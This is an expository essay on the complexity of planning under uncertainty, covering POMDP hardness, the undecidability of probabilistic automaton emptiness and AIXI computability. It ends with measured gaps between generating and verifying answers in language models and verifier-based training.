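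In flat domains the limit has the opposite effect. An agent that can observe the full state can find the best policy in polynomial time if the policy may have an entry for every state. If the plan must be much smaller than the domain, it has to treat some states alike, and choosing which ones to group is hard. The 1997 paper lists the existence problem for conditional and looping plans in flat domains as P-complete. The later version, which bounds the size of the plan, lists it as NP-complete.

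### Where the gap closes or reverses

Finding a looping plan in a succinct domain is no harder than evaluating one, at least in terms of complexity class. Both problems are PSPACE-complete, even if nothing is random and there is only one action.

This is because a short loop can run for a very long time. Suppose a domain has 60 yes-or-no variables that represent a number in binary, and its only action adds one. Starting from zero, the plan "repeat until every variable is 1" takes more than 10^18 steps. Counting is easy to predict, but the variables could instead represent the memory of a computer running an arbitrary program, with each action carrying out one step. Evaluating the loop then means finding out whether the program ever accepts its input. Searching for a plan adds nothing to this difficulty, because a method with polynomial memory can try all the small plans one at a time, reusing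 the same memory. In the notation of the general pattern, NP^PSPACE equals PSPACE.

The gap also closes for partially ordered plans if a plan is scored by its best order, because evaluating the plan then includes a search. The sand-castle paper gives an example with three digs and two builds, in which at least two digs must come before each build. This allows only two sequences. "Dig, dig, dig, build, build" succeeds with probability 0.656, and "dig, dig, build, dig, build" with probability 0.672, so the plan scores 0.672. Comparing two sequences is easy, but a plan with 20 unordered steps has up to 2.4 quintillion possible sequences, as with the van's addresses, and evaluating it means finding the best one.

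If a plan is instead scored by the average over its possible orders, evaluation in a flat domain is PP-complete and existence is NP-complete. Since PP contains NP, evaluation here is at least as hard as existence, and probably harder. An evaluator has to handle any plan she receives, including one with an enormous number of possible orders, while a planner can avoid such plans. A plan's best order scores at least as well as its average, so if any partially ordered plan is good enough, some fixed sequence is too. The planner can therefore consider only fixed sequences, which are easy to evaluate in a flat domain.

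This supports Christiano's advice to ask for a clearer answer. A manager who can't evaluate a loosely specified plan can insist on a fixed sequence without lowering the best achievable score. But a fixed sequence is easy to evaluate only in a flat domain. In a succinct domain, evaluating one is still PP-complete, and a manager who wants something easier to evaluate might have to accept a worse plan.

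### Settling for a good policy

Most people would be happy with a policy that is nearly as good as the best one. Lusena and colleagues show that for POMDPs, finding such a policy isn't much easier than finding the best one, at least if the algorithm has to work every time. For some other optimization problems, accepting a nearly optimal solution makes the search much easier.

Here, an *ε-approximation* is a polynomial-time algorithm whose policy earns at least 1 − ε times as much as the best policy, for every POMDP. If ε is 0.99, the policy only has to earn 1% of the maximum. No polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee even that for stationary policies unless P = NP.

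The proof again starts from a list of conditions on switches. The process goes through the conditions, and the agent chooses the settings of the switches in each one, one at a time. The agent observes only which switch it is setting, so a stationary policy has to choose the same setting whenever that switch comes up. Suppose the agent earns 200 points if its choices satisfy every condition and 1 point otherwise. If the conditions can all be satisfied, an algorithm that guarantees 1% of the maximum has to return a policy worth at least 2 points, and every policy worth more than 1 point satisfies all the conditions. Running the algorithm and evaluating its policy would therefore show whether the conditions have a solution, which would solve an NP-complete problem in polynomial time. A larger reward gives the same result for a guarantee of 0.1% or any other fixed fraction.

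Even a policy that does at least as well as the average is hard to find. Suppose there are 20 switches and only one setting satisfies all the conditions. Of the 1,048,576 stationary policies, one earns 200 points and the rest earn 1, so the average is about 1.0002 and only the best policy reaches it. Lusena and colleagues conclude that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a policy at least as good as the average. A policy chosen at random has an expected score equal to the average, but it will nearly always earn 1 point and fall just short.

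These examples depend on a large prize for getting everything right. A second proof, for blind agents, uses success probabilities, and a policy that misses one condition might seem almost as good as one that misses none. When the planning problem selects one of ten conditions at random, a sequence that violates one of them still succeeds 90% of the time. Lusena and colleagues widen the difference by chaining together m² copies of the problem, where m is the number of conditions, and rewarding the agent only for getting through all of them. With ten conditions there are 100 copies. If no setting satisfies all the conditions, the agent has at most a 90% chance in each copy, so its chance of getting through all 100 is at most 0.9^100, or less than 1 in 37,000. If some setting does satisfy them, the agent can repeat it in every copy and succeed with certainty. An algorithm that could tell a success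 rate near 1 from one near 0 could therefore determine whether such a setting exists.

A policy that uses the agent's whole history may be too long for any fast algorithm to write out. Lusena and colleagues therefore ask only for an estimate of the best achievable score. A polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an estimate within any fixed percentage of it only if P = PSPACE, which theorists consider even less likely than P = NP.

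An evaluator who accepts a small error can therefore usually avoid the hardness, but a planner who accepts one generally can't. A succinct description makes a plan easy to simulate, because a computer can sample the next state's variables one at a time. As with the van, simulation fails only on near-ties. The chained problem has no near-ties, since the best chance of success is either certainty or close to zero, yet finding a good sequence is still NP-hard.

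Allowing an error of a fixed number of points doesn't help either, if rewards have no upper limit. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 leaves the problem essentially unchanged, but an error of five points is then equivalent to 0.005 points on the original scale. Lusena and colleagues use this to show that guaranteeing a score within a fixed number of points of the best is often equivalent to being able to get within any chosen percentage of it. The argument doesn't apply if the score is a probability, because a probability can't be scaled above 1.

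Their strongest result concerns succinct MDPs, where the agent sees the full state. Finding a policy whose value is within a fixed amount of the best possible is EXP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can do it for every succinct MDP, even if P = NP. The proof uses rewards so large that writing one out in full would take exponentially many digits, so the result isn't much evidence about problems with ordinary rewards.

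### Choosing between speed and a guarantee

Most of these proofs encode a logic puzzle as a planning problem, so they don't show that typical planning problems are hard. Lusena and colleagues mention one maze in which the agent needs only one bit of memory to act optimally. They also cite an algorithm for POMDPs in which only a limited number of states look alike to the agent. Whatever that limit is, the algorithm can get within a fixed margin of the best policy if the score is the probability of reaching a goal.

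They advise designers to stop seeking guarantees of both speed and quality from the same general method. Exact algorithms for POMDPs take exponential time in the worst case, and faster methods give up the guarantee of quality. For example, an agent can find its most likely state and act as if it were certain of it. A driver who did this would treat a bridge with a 60% chance of being clear as though it were clear. This is often good enough, but it never gives the driver a reason to find out more, such as by listening to a traffic report.

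Designers then have to judge such methods by how well they perform in practice or in simulation. The van's dispatcher may learn from a simulation that a rule works about 91% of the time, but not whether another rule would work 92% or 99% of the time.

Littman and colleagues were hopeful about small plans in succinct domains. Programs could already solve many practical NP-complete problems, and early experiments suggested that random problems from PP behave much like random problems from NP. They therefore thought similar methods might work for NP^PP, and cited planning programs that researchers had begun to develop using this idea.

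## Planning without a time limit

The limits on steps and plan size meant that a program could in principle try every allowed plan. Without such a limit, any given finite plan is still easy to evaluate in a flat domain, but no algorithm can always tell whether a good enough plan exists.

### Plans as words

The simplest case is an agent that sees nothing and has to choose all its actions in advance. Theorists study this case as a *probabilistic finite automaton* (PFA). A PFA reads a string of letters and moves at random among a finite number of states, with probabilities that depend on its current state and the letter. It accepts the string if it finishes in one of a designated set of states. A PFA is a POMDP in which every state gives the same observation. The letters are actions, the string is a plan, and the probability of acceptance is the plan's chance of success.

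The sand-castle domain becomes a PFA with the letters d for "dig" and b for "build", and it accepts a word if there is a castle at the end. It accepts "ddb" with probability 0.4375. In general,

acceptance probability = π M₁ M₂ … M_m f,

where π lists the probabilities of the starting states, M_k is the table of transition probabilities for the k-th letter, and f has a 1 for each accepting state and a 0 for the others.

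The *emptiness problem* is to decide whether a PFA accepts any word with a probability above a given threshold. For the sand castle, the answer is yes for every threshold below 1, because building n times succeeds with probability 1 − (3/4)^n. Seventeen attempts are enough for 99%. But no algorithm solves the problem for every PFA.

*Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable* (Rote, 2024) traces the history of this theorem. Masakazu Nasu and Namio Honda first proved it in 1969. Azaria Paz reproduced their proof in a 1971 monograph, and most later papers credit Paz, although he credited Nasu and Honda. Volker Claus published a second proof in 1981, which researchers then forgot. Anne Condon and Richard Lipton sketched a completely different proof in 1989, as a step in a paper about interactive proofs.

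For any threshold strictly between 0 and 1, the problem is undecidable even if there are only two actions and every transition probability is 0, 1/2 or 1.

### Turning a word puzzle into a planning problem

Rote (2025) needs only seven states in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness Is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton*. He starts from the Post Correspondence Problem, a puzzle about tiles with one word on the top half and another on the bottom. The player has an unlimited supply of each kind of tile and tries to lay some in a row so that the top and bottom spell the same string. For example, if one tile has "a" above "ab" and another has "bb" above "b", laying them in that order spells "abb" on both halves. No algorithm can tell for every set of tiles whether a solution exists, although some sets obviously have none, such as a set in which every top word is longer than the word below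 it.

Rote writes "a" as 11 and "b" as 12, and reads each string as a decimal, so "ab" becomes 0.1112. Let x be the decimal for the top row and y the decimal for the bottom row. Putting a tile in front divides each decimal by a power of 100 and adds the decimal for the tile's own string. For example, putting "a" in front of "b" gives 0.11 + 0.12/100 = 0.1112. The new values of x, x², y, y² and xy are weighted sums of the old ones and the constant 1, and the weights depend only on the tile. A 6×6 table can therefore represent each tile, and multiplying the tables corresponds to laying the tiles side by side.

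These six numbers are enough to test whether the rows are equal. The test computes

score = 1/(99 × 10^(2n)) − (x − y)²,

where n is the number of digits in the top row. The first term is a small bonus. If the rows are equal, the second term is zero and the score is positive. If they differ, the second term is always larger than the bonus:

| Top row | Bottom row | Bonus | (x − y)² | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
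| 11 | 11 | 0.00000101 | 0 | 0.00000101 |
| 11 | 12 | 0.00000101 | 0.0001 | −0.000099 |
| 11 | 1111 | 0.00000101 | 0.00000121 | −0.0000002 |

The last case is close because one row is just the start of the other, but the score still has the right sign.

The tables can't yet serve as transition probabilities, because some of the numbers in them are negative or don't add up to 1. Rote adds a seventh state and then averages each table with a completely random jump among the seven states, giving the jump a weight of 99% and the original table 1%. This makes every entry positive. He also adjusts the starting probabilities, which raises every word's result by exactly 1/7. For a row of m tiles,

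acceptance probability = 1/7 + score × 0.01^m / 14.

A single tile with 11 on both halves gives an acceptance probability of 1/7 plus about 0.0000000007. A tile with 11 above 12 gives 1/7 minus about 0.00000007. A word's acceptance probability exceeds 1/7 exactly when its tiles solve the puzzle, so an algorithm for the emptiness problem would also solve the Post Correspondence Problem.

The number of letters depends on the choice of puzzles. Yuri Matiyasevich and Géraud Sénizergues constructed undecidable puzzles with seven tiles, in which every solution must begin with a particular tile. Only the top word of that tile varies between puzzles. Rote builds this first tile into the starting distribution, which leaves six letters with fixed transition probabilities. The abstract of the published paper gives five letters, but the theorem and its proof give six. Five letters are enough in a variant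 with six states, where each state has its own probability of acceptance. Four letters are enough if the transition probabilities may also vary. That version uses Turlough Neary's puzzles with five tiles. Rote found a mistake in Neary's proof and explains how to fix it.

Evaluating a word takes little work. Each letter requires multiplying a list of seven numbers by a 7×7 table, which is 49 multiplications, so a word of 1,000 letters needs 49,000. The exact fractions get longer as the word gets longer, but the total work grows polynomially with the word's length. But no algorithm can decide, for every starting distribution, whether some word has a value above 1/7. Like other hardness results, this one applies to the whole family of starting distributions, not to any single one.

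Claus showed that the problem is decidable for PFAs with two states. Nobody knows whether it is decidable for three to six states. Rote's method needs at least six dimensions to hold the two strings and compare them, and he expects a proof for five or fewer states to need a completely different approach.

### When near-ties aren't to blame

This construction depends on very small differences in acceptance probability. Every word's probability is within 0.00002 of 1/7, so anyone who only wanted a rough answer could say "about 1/7" without calculating anything. If undecidability always depended on differences this small, it would hardly matter to a planner.

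Condon and Lipton's proof shows that it doesn't. For any small margin ε, they describe PFAs for which either some word has an acceptance probability above 1 − ε or every word has one below ε, and no algorithm can determine which. Each plan is a record of a computer's whole run, and the PFA is designed to accept only correct records of runs that halt. The computer keeps its data in two counters, which may grow without limit, so a PFA can't store their values. It uses coin tosses to compare them instead, an idea from Rūsiņš Freivalds.

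Suppose one part of the record has i marks and another has j, and the PFA has to check that i = j. The chance that 2i tosses all come up heads, plus the chance that 2j tosses do, is 2^(−2i) + 2^(−2j). If i = j, this sum equals twice the chance that i + j tosses all come up heads. Otherwise, it is at least a quarter larger. For i = j = 3, both quantities are 2/64. For i = 3 and j = 4, the first is 5/256 and the second is 4/256. During each series of tosses, the PFA needs to remember only whether it has seen tails. Over many repetitions, the difference shows whether i = j.

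Hugo Gimbert and Youssouf Oualhadj found a way in 2010 to widen the margin of any PFA. Suppose we have a PFA called A, and want to know whether it accepts any word with a probability above 1/2. We build a larger PFA, B, that works in rounds. In each round it tosses a coin and then runs A on the same word n times:

- On heads, B accepts for good if A accepted every time.
- On tails, B rejects for good if A rejected every time.
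- Otherwise B goes on to the next round.

If A accepts the word with probability 0.51 and n is 200, B is (0.51/0.49)^200, or about 3,000, times as likely to accept in a given round as to reject. Most rounds end without a decision. The plan needs more than 10^59 rounds to have a good chance of reaching a decision, but its length has no limit. If A accepts no word with probability above 1/2, rejection is always at least as likely as acceptance, so B never accepts with probability above 1/2. With a coin that lands heads only 1% of the time, B accepts with probability at most 1% when A has no suitable word, and a larger n still brings the success rate close to 100% when A has one.

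So no algorithm can tell the PFAs that have a plan that almost certainly succeeds from those in which every plan fails at least 99% of the time. Rote shows that this is true even for PFAs with 15 states and six letters. Accepting a large error still helps the evaluator, as it did with a fixed number of steps, but it doesn't help the planner.

### Knowing when to stop looking

The emptiness problem is undecidable, but a program can still find a successful plan whenever one exists. It calculates the acceptance probability of every one-letter word, then every two-letter word, and so on. If any word exceeds the threshold, the program will reach it after finitely many steps. In Rote's version, which has a four-letter alphabet, at most one word exceeds the threshold. That alphabet gives about a trillion words of length 20 alone, so the search may take far longer than anyone can wait.

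If no such word exists, the search never ends. Failed attempts can't show that there is no successful plan, because the shortest one may be longer than any plan tried so far. We also can't calculate in advance how long to search. If a formula gave an upper limit on the length of the shortest successful plan, a program could decide the emptiness problem by trying every plan up to that length and answering "no" if they all failed. Since the emptiness problem is undecidable, the length of the shortest successful plan must grow faster than any computable function of the domain's size.

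Demanding a proof doesn't close this gap. The plan itself proves a "yes". Suppose that a reliable proof system, whose proofs a computer can check, also had a proof for every correct "no". We could then search at the same time for a good enough plan and for a proof that none exists, and one of the searches would always succeed. That would decide the emptiness problem, which no algorithm can do, so every such system lacks a proof for some domains in which no plan is good enough.

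A best plan may not exist. In the sand-castle domain, each extra attempt at building raises the chance of success, which approaches 1, so no finite plan is best. For a general PFA, the search finds better and better plans, but nobody can always tell how much better the next one could be.

The difficulty is in learning that a goal is out of reach. Just as running a program will eventually reveal that it halts if it does, an agent with unlimited time can find a good plan if there is one. But as with the halting problem, no method always works for deciding when to give up and do something else.

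### Other ways of adding up rewards

Madani, Hanks and Condon extended the result from automata to planning in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning and Infinite-Horizon Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems* (1999) and a longer version, *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (2003). They proved that no algorithm can always decide whether some plan's chance of reaching a goal exceeds a threshold. Nor can any algorithm always decide whether some policy beats a threshold for total reward (with or without discounting), for average reward per step, or for keeping out of certain states.

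The question about reaching a goal is the emptiness problem. We can reduce it to a question about total or average reward by adding an action called "stop" to the PFA. If the agent stops in an accepting state, it moves to a goal state and stays there. If it stops anywhere else, it moves to a dead end. With one point for reaching the goal state, the expected total reward is the probability that the PFA accepts the word before "stop". With one point for every step spent in the goal state, the expected long-run average reward is that same probability. An algorithm for either kind of reward would therefore solve the emptiness problem.

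These constructions need no observations, so the results apply to POMDPs in general, which include blind agents as a special case. Observations can make a particular problem easier, but they can't make the general problem decidable. Succinct descriptions can't either, because they can also describe any small flat domain.

*Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* argues that average reward is the best criterion for many practical agents. A robot or an internet agent may take an enormous number of actions, with no natural end and no reason to value later rewards less than earlier ones. The paper places the remaining average-reward problems for succinct domains, such as those where the agent sees the full state, in EXP and NEXP. (NEXP is like NP but allows exponential rather than polynomial time.) These problems are decidable, though solving them can be extremely slow.

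### What discounting changes

If the agent discounts later rewards, stopping after a long word earns very little, so the construction with "stop" no longer works without a small change. The agent now earns λ points for every letter it uses, where λ is the PFA's threshold. Once it stops, it earns one point per step forever if it stopped in an accepting state, and nothing otherwise.

With a discount factor of 0.95, one point per step forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 points. An agent that stops after a word of n letters with acceptance probability p therefore expects

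20 × [λ + 0.95^n × (p − λ)].

An agent that never stops gets exactly 20λ. So some policy earns more than 20λ if and only if some word has an acceptance probability above λ, and no algorithm can decide in general whether such a word exists.

However, the margin shrinks as the word gets longer. Suppose λ is 1/2 and the only good plan is a word of 200 letters with a 99% chance of acceptance. Following it earns about 10.0003 points, while never stopping earns 10. The answer to the exact question depends on this difference, which few people would care about.

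A planner who tolerates a small error can use the same shrinkage to find a good policy. Suppose that all rewards are between 0 and 1, the discount factor is 0.95, and the planner wants to come within 0.01 points of the best possible total:

1. After N steps, the most that all later rewards can add is 0.95^N + 0.95^(N+1) + … = 20 × 0.95^N.
2. This is at most 0.01 if 0.95^N is at most 0.0005.
3. For N = 148 the later rewards could still add 0.0101, but for N = 149 they can add at most 0.0096.

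So planning for 149 steps is enough. There are only finitely many policies for 149 steps, so a program can evaluate them all, pick the best, and let the agent do anything afterwards. No other policy can beat the result by more than 0.01 points.

This shows only that a near-optimal policy is computable, and the method may be far too slow to use. A blind agent with six actions has about 10^116 possible sequences of 149 steps, and the results for a fixed number of steps suggest that no method is fast in every case. The number of steps needed also rises with the discount factor, reaching about 11,500 for a factor of 0.999 and the same tolerance, and no number is enough without discounting.

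### Two meanings of "near-optimal"

According to some sources, near-optimal policies are not computable. *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, a 1999 survey by Craig Boutilier, Thomas Dean and Steve Hanks, states that finding "optimal or near-optimal solutions" to discounted infinite-horizon POMDPs is undecidable. In their abstract, Madani and colleagues list discounted reward among their criteria and then write that their results "apply to corresponding approximation problems as well".

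Both statements are too broad if "near-optimal" means within a fixed number of points of the best score (an additive error), because the calculation above finds such a policy for any discounted POMDP whose rewards have a known limit. They can be true in other senses, depending on whether the error is additive or relative (a percentage of the best score) and whether the agent discounts.

Without discounting, approximating the best success probability is undecidable, whether the error is absolute or relative. An estimate within 0.1 or within 10% of the true value would distinguish PFAs with an almost certain plan from those in which every plan nearly always fails, which no algorithm can do in general. *Stochastic Processes with Expected Stopping Time* states that all approximation problems about probabilistic automata are undecidable, even for the basic task of reaching a goal.

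With discounting, a relative guarantee is still possible if no reward is negative. The planner checks whether the agent can reach a positive reward, which only requires tracing which states can follow which. If the agent can, the path to that reward sets a lower bound on the best score, and the planner can choose a tolerance equal to a small percentage of that bound. For example, if some policy earns at least 0.5 points, a score within 0.005 points of the best is also within 1% of it.

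If rewards can be negative, no algorithm can estimate the best score with a guaranteed percentage error. In a modified version of the example, the letters earn nothing, and stopping earns 1 − λ points in an accepting state and −λ points elsewhere. Stopping after n letters is then worth 0.95^n × (p − λ), and never stopping is worth 0. The best score is positive, though possibly tiny, if some word has p > λ, and 0 otherwise. An estimate with a guaranteed percentage error would have to be positive in the first case and 0 in the second, so computing it would solve the emptiness problem. An additive estimate would not, because it can return 0 when the best score is tiny.

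| Question | Without discounting | With discounting and bounded rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Does any policy beat an exact threshold? | Undecidable | Undecidable |
| What is the best score, to within a small fixed amount? | Undecidable | Computable |
| What is the best score, to within a fixed percentage? | Undecidable | Computable if no reward is negative, undecidable otherwise |

With no time limit, planning under uncertainty is undecidable if the question is whether any plan scores above an exact threshold. An agent that discounts future rewards and accepts a score slightly below the best can find a plan in principle, but the amount of computation is an obstacle.

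### Restrictions that make planning decidable

Discounting makes approximation possible because each step reduces the importance of everything that comes later, a property called contraction. *Ergodic Unobservable MDPs* (2024) points out that long-run average reward lacks this property, which is the main reason it is difficult to analyse. The paper identifies a class of problems with blind agents where approximation is still decidable. In an ergodic process, the effects of the distant past fade, so recent actions almost determine how likely each state is. A planner can then get a good estimate without considering the agent's full history of actions.

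The exact question can remain undecidable even when the effect of earlier letters fades quickly. In Rote's seven-state PFA, every letter gives 99% weight to a completely random jump, so this effect soon becomes minute, but its sign still determines whether a word's acceptance probability exceeds 1/7.

Another restriction limits the agent's memory. *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (2013) explains that requiring only that the memory be finite leaves threshold questions about reaching a goal undecidable, because finite memory is all the agent needs for these goals. For example, a blind agent can carry out a plan of a million letters by counting to a million.

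A fixed limit on memory works better. Suppose a blind agent has six actions and two memory states. For each memory state, its policy specifies an action and the next memory state, so there are (6 × 2)² = 144 policies without randomization. A program can evaluate each one exactly by solving a set of linear equations, even if the policy runs forever. With ten memory states there are 60^10 policies, or about 6 × 10^17, still a finite number. However, a negative answer rules out only policies within the memory limit, and a larger policy might do much better.

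Decidability also depends on how certain success must be. It is decidable whether a blind agent has a finite plan that is *certain* to reach the goal, because the planner can ignore the probabilities and track only which states are possible after each action. Seven states give 127 possible combinations, so a plan that never repeats a combination can visit at most 127. But it is undecidable in general whether there are plans whose chance of success comes as close to 1 as we like, which theorists call *limit-sure* success. In the sand castle example, no finite plan is certain to produce a castle, but long enough plans come arbitrarily close to certainty.

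Limiting memory makes the limit-sure question easier too. *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (2024) shows that the question is NP-complete if the policy may use only a small amount of memory.

### An agent that only has to read its reward

The planner knows the rules of the domain in all these examples, but AIXI, the idealized agent in Armstrong's argument, doesn't. It considers every program that could be producing its observations and gives more weight to shorter programs. Its reward arrives as part of its input, so scoring outcomes is extremely easy.

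In *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), Jan Leike and AIXI's inventor, Marcus Hutter, studied how uncomputable AIXI is. They use the idea of a *limit-computable* function, which is one where a program can keep printing guesses and eventually settle on the right answer, though it may never be possible to tell that it has settled. The halting problem is limit-computable because a program can guess "never halts" while it runs the program in question, and change its guess if that program stops.

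Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI isn't limit-computable, so no program can settle on AIXI's actions even with unlimited time to revise its guesses. But a version of AIXI that only needs to come within a fixed amount ε of the best expected reward is limit-computable. The tolerance helps when two actions are exactly equally good, because improving estimates may keep changing which one seems better. An agent that accepts a small loss can choose either action once the estimates are close enough.

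Even this version would not be a usable agent, because nobody could tell in general when its current guess was final. Much of the difficulty comes from AIXI's predictions, which depend on which programs will ever produce a further observation. If AIXI discounted its rewards and somebody gave it a computable model of its environment, it could find a near-optimal policy by looking a fixed number of steps ahead, as in the calculation with 149 steps. Without such a model, no computer could work out which action best serves AIXI's goal, even though anyone could easily score how well the goal was met.

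## Measured gaps between producing and checking in AI systems

People often ask language models both to write answers and to judge them, so researchers can measure both abilities in the same system. Models are better at checking answers than producing them on some tasks, but on others checking adds almost nothing.

### Two meanings of "gap"

Suppose a model answers every question in a test k times. Researchers can then compute three scores:

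- the chance that a single answer is right;
- *pass@k*, the share of questions for which at least one of the k answers is right;
- the share of questions for which a checker picks a right answer out of the k.

Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, measured all three for Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta. They took four sets of questions on mathematics, science and general knowledge and had the model answer each question 100 times. They then compared ways of picking one answer, including majority vote, which takes the most common answer, and self-verification, in which the model judges its own answers. Their method, Weaver, estimates how reliable each of up to 33 models is and then combines their judgments.

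| How the answer is chosen | Right | Gain over a single answer | Shortfall from pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single answer | 68.4% | – | 23.5 points |
| Self-verification | 68.2% | −0.2 points | 23.7 points |
| Majority vote | 72.2% | 3.8 points | 19.7 points |
| Weaver | 87.7% | 19.3 points | 4.2 points |
| A perfect checker (pass@100) | 91.9% | 23.5 points | 0 |

(The paper prints an average of 66.9% for self-verification, but the four scores in its table average 68.2%.)

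Saad-Falcon and colleagues call the shortfall the "generation-verification gap". *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) had already used that name for the gain in accuracy when a model keeps only the answers that a checker approves. A large gap therefore means a good checker in the older paper and a bad one in the newer paper. Llama's self-verification has a gap of about zero by one definition and nearly 24 points by the other.

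The shortfall can exaggerate what a model is able to produce. Three of the four sets are multiple choice, and guessing at random among four options would give a pass@100 of nearly 100%, because at least one of the 100 tries would almost certainly be right.

A shortfall can also have more than one cause. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) studies a model that writes several programs, then writes tests to choose among them. If no program is correct, the model has failed at producing. If one is correct but the model picks a wrong one, it has failed at checking. Either the tests were too weak, because both programs passed and failed exactly the same tests, or the tests separated the two and the model misused the results.

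Neither definition includes the amount of compute used. Weaver's checking is much more accurate than Llama's single answers, but it takes more than 30 calls to other models to judge an answer, while a majority vote takes none.

### Why a measured gap isn't a complexity class

A measured gap between producing and checking applies to one model on one set of tasks, with one way of asking it to check, whereas complexity classes cover every possible method and problems of every size.

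A model may be unable to check answers reliably even when a fast way of checking exists. Song and colleagues gave several models 288 Sudoku puzzles on a 4×4 grid. There are only 288 completed grids of that size, so a short program could quickly try them all, and checking a grid means looking at twelve groups of four numbers. Yet among the Qwen-2 models, only the largest benefited from checking its own answers. Its accuracy rose from 8.8% to 25.8%, while the smaller models solved about 2% of the puzzles or fewer.

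A model can also miss a shortcut when it checks an answer. Freivalds found a way to check whether A × B = C, where A, B and C are tables of numbers, without recomputing the product. His method picks a random list r of 0s and 1s and compares A × (B × r) with C × r. If C is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time, so twenty rounds miss an error with a probability below one in a million. For tables with 1,000 rows and columns, this takes about 60 million multiplications instead of a billion. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless states that checking a product offers no shortcut over computing it. If a model checks by recomputing the product, checking will seem as hard as producing.

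The wording of the request also matters. When Song and colleagues used the probability of the label "Correct" as a score, some medium-sized models gained nothing, but the same models gained when asked to explain their judgement first.

### Models that check their own answers

Lu and colleagues tested 37 models with up to 72 billion parameters on nine sets of tasks. They measured the gain from checking as the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. Models gained most when a model from a different family checked their answers, such as Qwen checking Llama, and least when they checked their own. The more a checker's own solutions resembled the ones it was judging, the more wrong answers it accepted.

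The strongest reasoning models gained almost nothing from a separate round of self-checking, probably because they had already checked their work while solving the problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the Qwen3 models' solutions and 73% of the DeepSeek models', but in only 1–2% of those from older families. A small measured gap between producing and checking in the reasoning models therefore doesn't show that checking is useless.

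Tasks that were easy to solve also tended to be easy to check, so checking was least reliable on the hardest problems, where it was most needed. Song and colleagues found something similar when they varied the producer and the checker separately. A stronger checker increased the gain from checking, but a stronger producer reduced it because its mistakes were harder to spot.

According to *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a model checking its own answers to OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level problems, flagged only 9–13% of the wrong ones. The answers it flagged were nearly always wrong. If a model gets 60 out of 100 problems right and flags four of its 40 mistakes, discarding those four raises the share of correct answers from 60% to only 62.5%. By contrast, tests that ran the model's code caught 82–91% of failures.

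Some evidence suggests that checking is easier than producing for AI systems. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) finds that smaller models judge proofs with an accuracy within about 10% of the best models', despite being weaker at solving problems. Combining several differently worded requests brought the small model Qwen3.5-35B level with Gemini 3.1 Pro. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) divides checking into searching for possible errors and judging each one. Its results suggest that models judge a specific suspected error more easily than a whole solution, as Christiano expected of people reviewing software.

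### Recognizing a fact before recalling it

The evidence on factual questions seems to conflict. Song and colleagues tested models on 3,610 trivia questions and found that filtering answers by the models' own checks improved accuracy by less than one percentage point. They suggested that recognizing the right answer takes the same knowledge as producing it.

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight models on 150 invented facts, such as a made-up cure for a made-up disease, and tested the models after every pass through the data. Each model learned to tell true statements from false ones before it could supply the answers itself. When training moved on to unrelated facts, recall of the original facts collapsed, while recognition declined more slowly.

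GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 showed the same order in tests using share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could neither recall nor recognize the answer for the most obscure events. They could recognize but not recall it for better-documented events, and could do both for the best-documented ones.

The two results are compatible because they measure different things. Davidson and colleagues asked whether a model can tell a right answer from a wrong one more often than chance. To improve its own answers, it has to do this when most of the candidates may be wrong. If a share p of the answers are right, and the checker accepts right answers with probability a and wrong ones with probability b, then

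share of accepted answers that are right = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b).

Suppose a model recalls a fact correctly 5% of the time and, when checking answers, accepts 70% of right ones and 30% of wrong ones. It recognizes facts far better than it recalls them, but keeping only the answers it accepts raises its accuracy from 5% to only about 11%.

Checking can also lag behind producing. When Davidson and colleagues trained models to replace a learned answer with a new one, the models began giving the new answer but still accepted the old one. The training had included no signal that the old answer was wrong.

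### Training on answers that a program can check

The most important use of checking in current AI is in training. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, the model attempts a problem several times, and a program gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0, for example by comparing the final answer with an answer key. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely. A common version compares attempts at the same problem, so if every attempt fails, the model learns nothing from that problem.

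Training against an answer key, which doesn't require anyone to write out solutions or judge each attempt, can teach a model to check answers as well as produce them. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), the model is given a candidate answer, labels it right or wrong, and earns a reward if the label is correct according to the answer key. Models trained this way also became better at solving problems.

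The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025), turned the success of such training into a general claim, which he calls "verifier's law". It holds that the ease of training an AI to do a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", and that AI will solve every task that is easy to check and possible to solve. He lists five conditions:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
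2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Many solutions can be checked at the same time.
4. The result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
5. Solutions can be ranked by how good they are, rather than only marked right or wrong.

Wei acknowledges that checking isn't always easier than producing an answer. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as checking the sum, and it takes a moment to propose a diet of bison and broccoli but years to find out whether it is healthy. He also points out that people can make a task easier to check by first writing an answer key or a good set of tests. This takes work, but anyone can then reuse the key or tests on millions of attempts.

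Wei's main evidence for the law is that most AI benchmarks are easy to check and that AI has so far solved them. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as he notes, benchmarks that fail the first four conditions would struggle to become popular, so we have few records of how AI does on tasks that are hard to check. The law is also hard to refute because it covers only tasks that are "possible to solve", and a defender can say that an unsolved task may be impossible. Wei also makes a more specific prediction that within the next few years, AI will solve every solvable problem that meets all five conditions.

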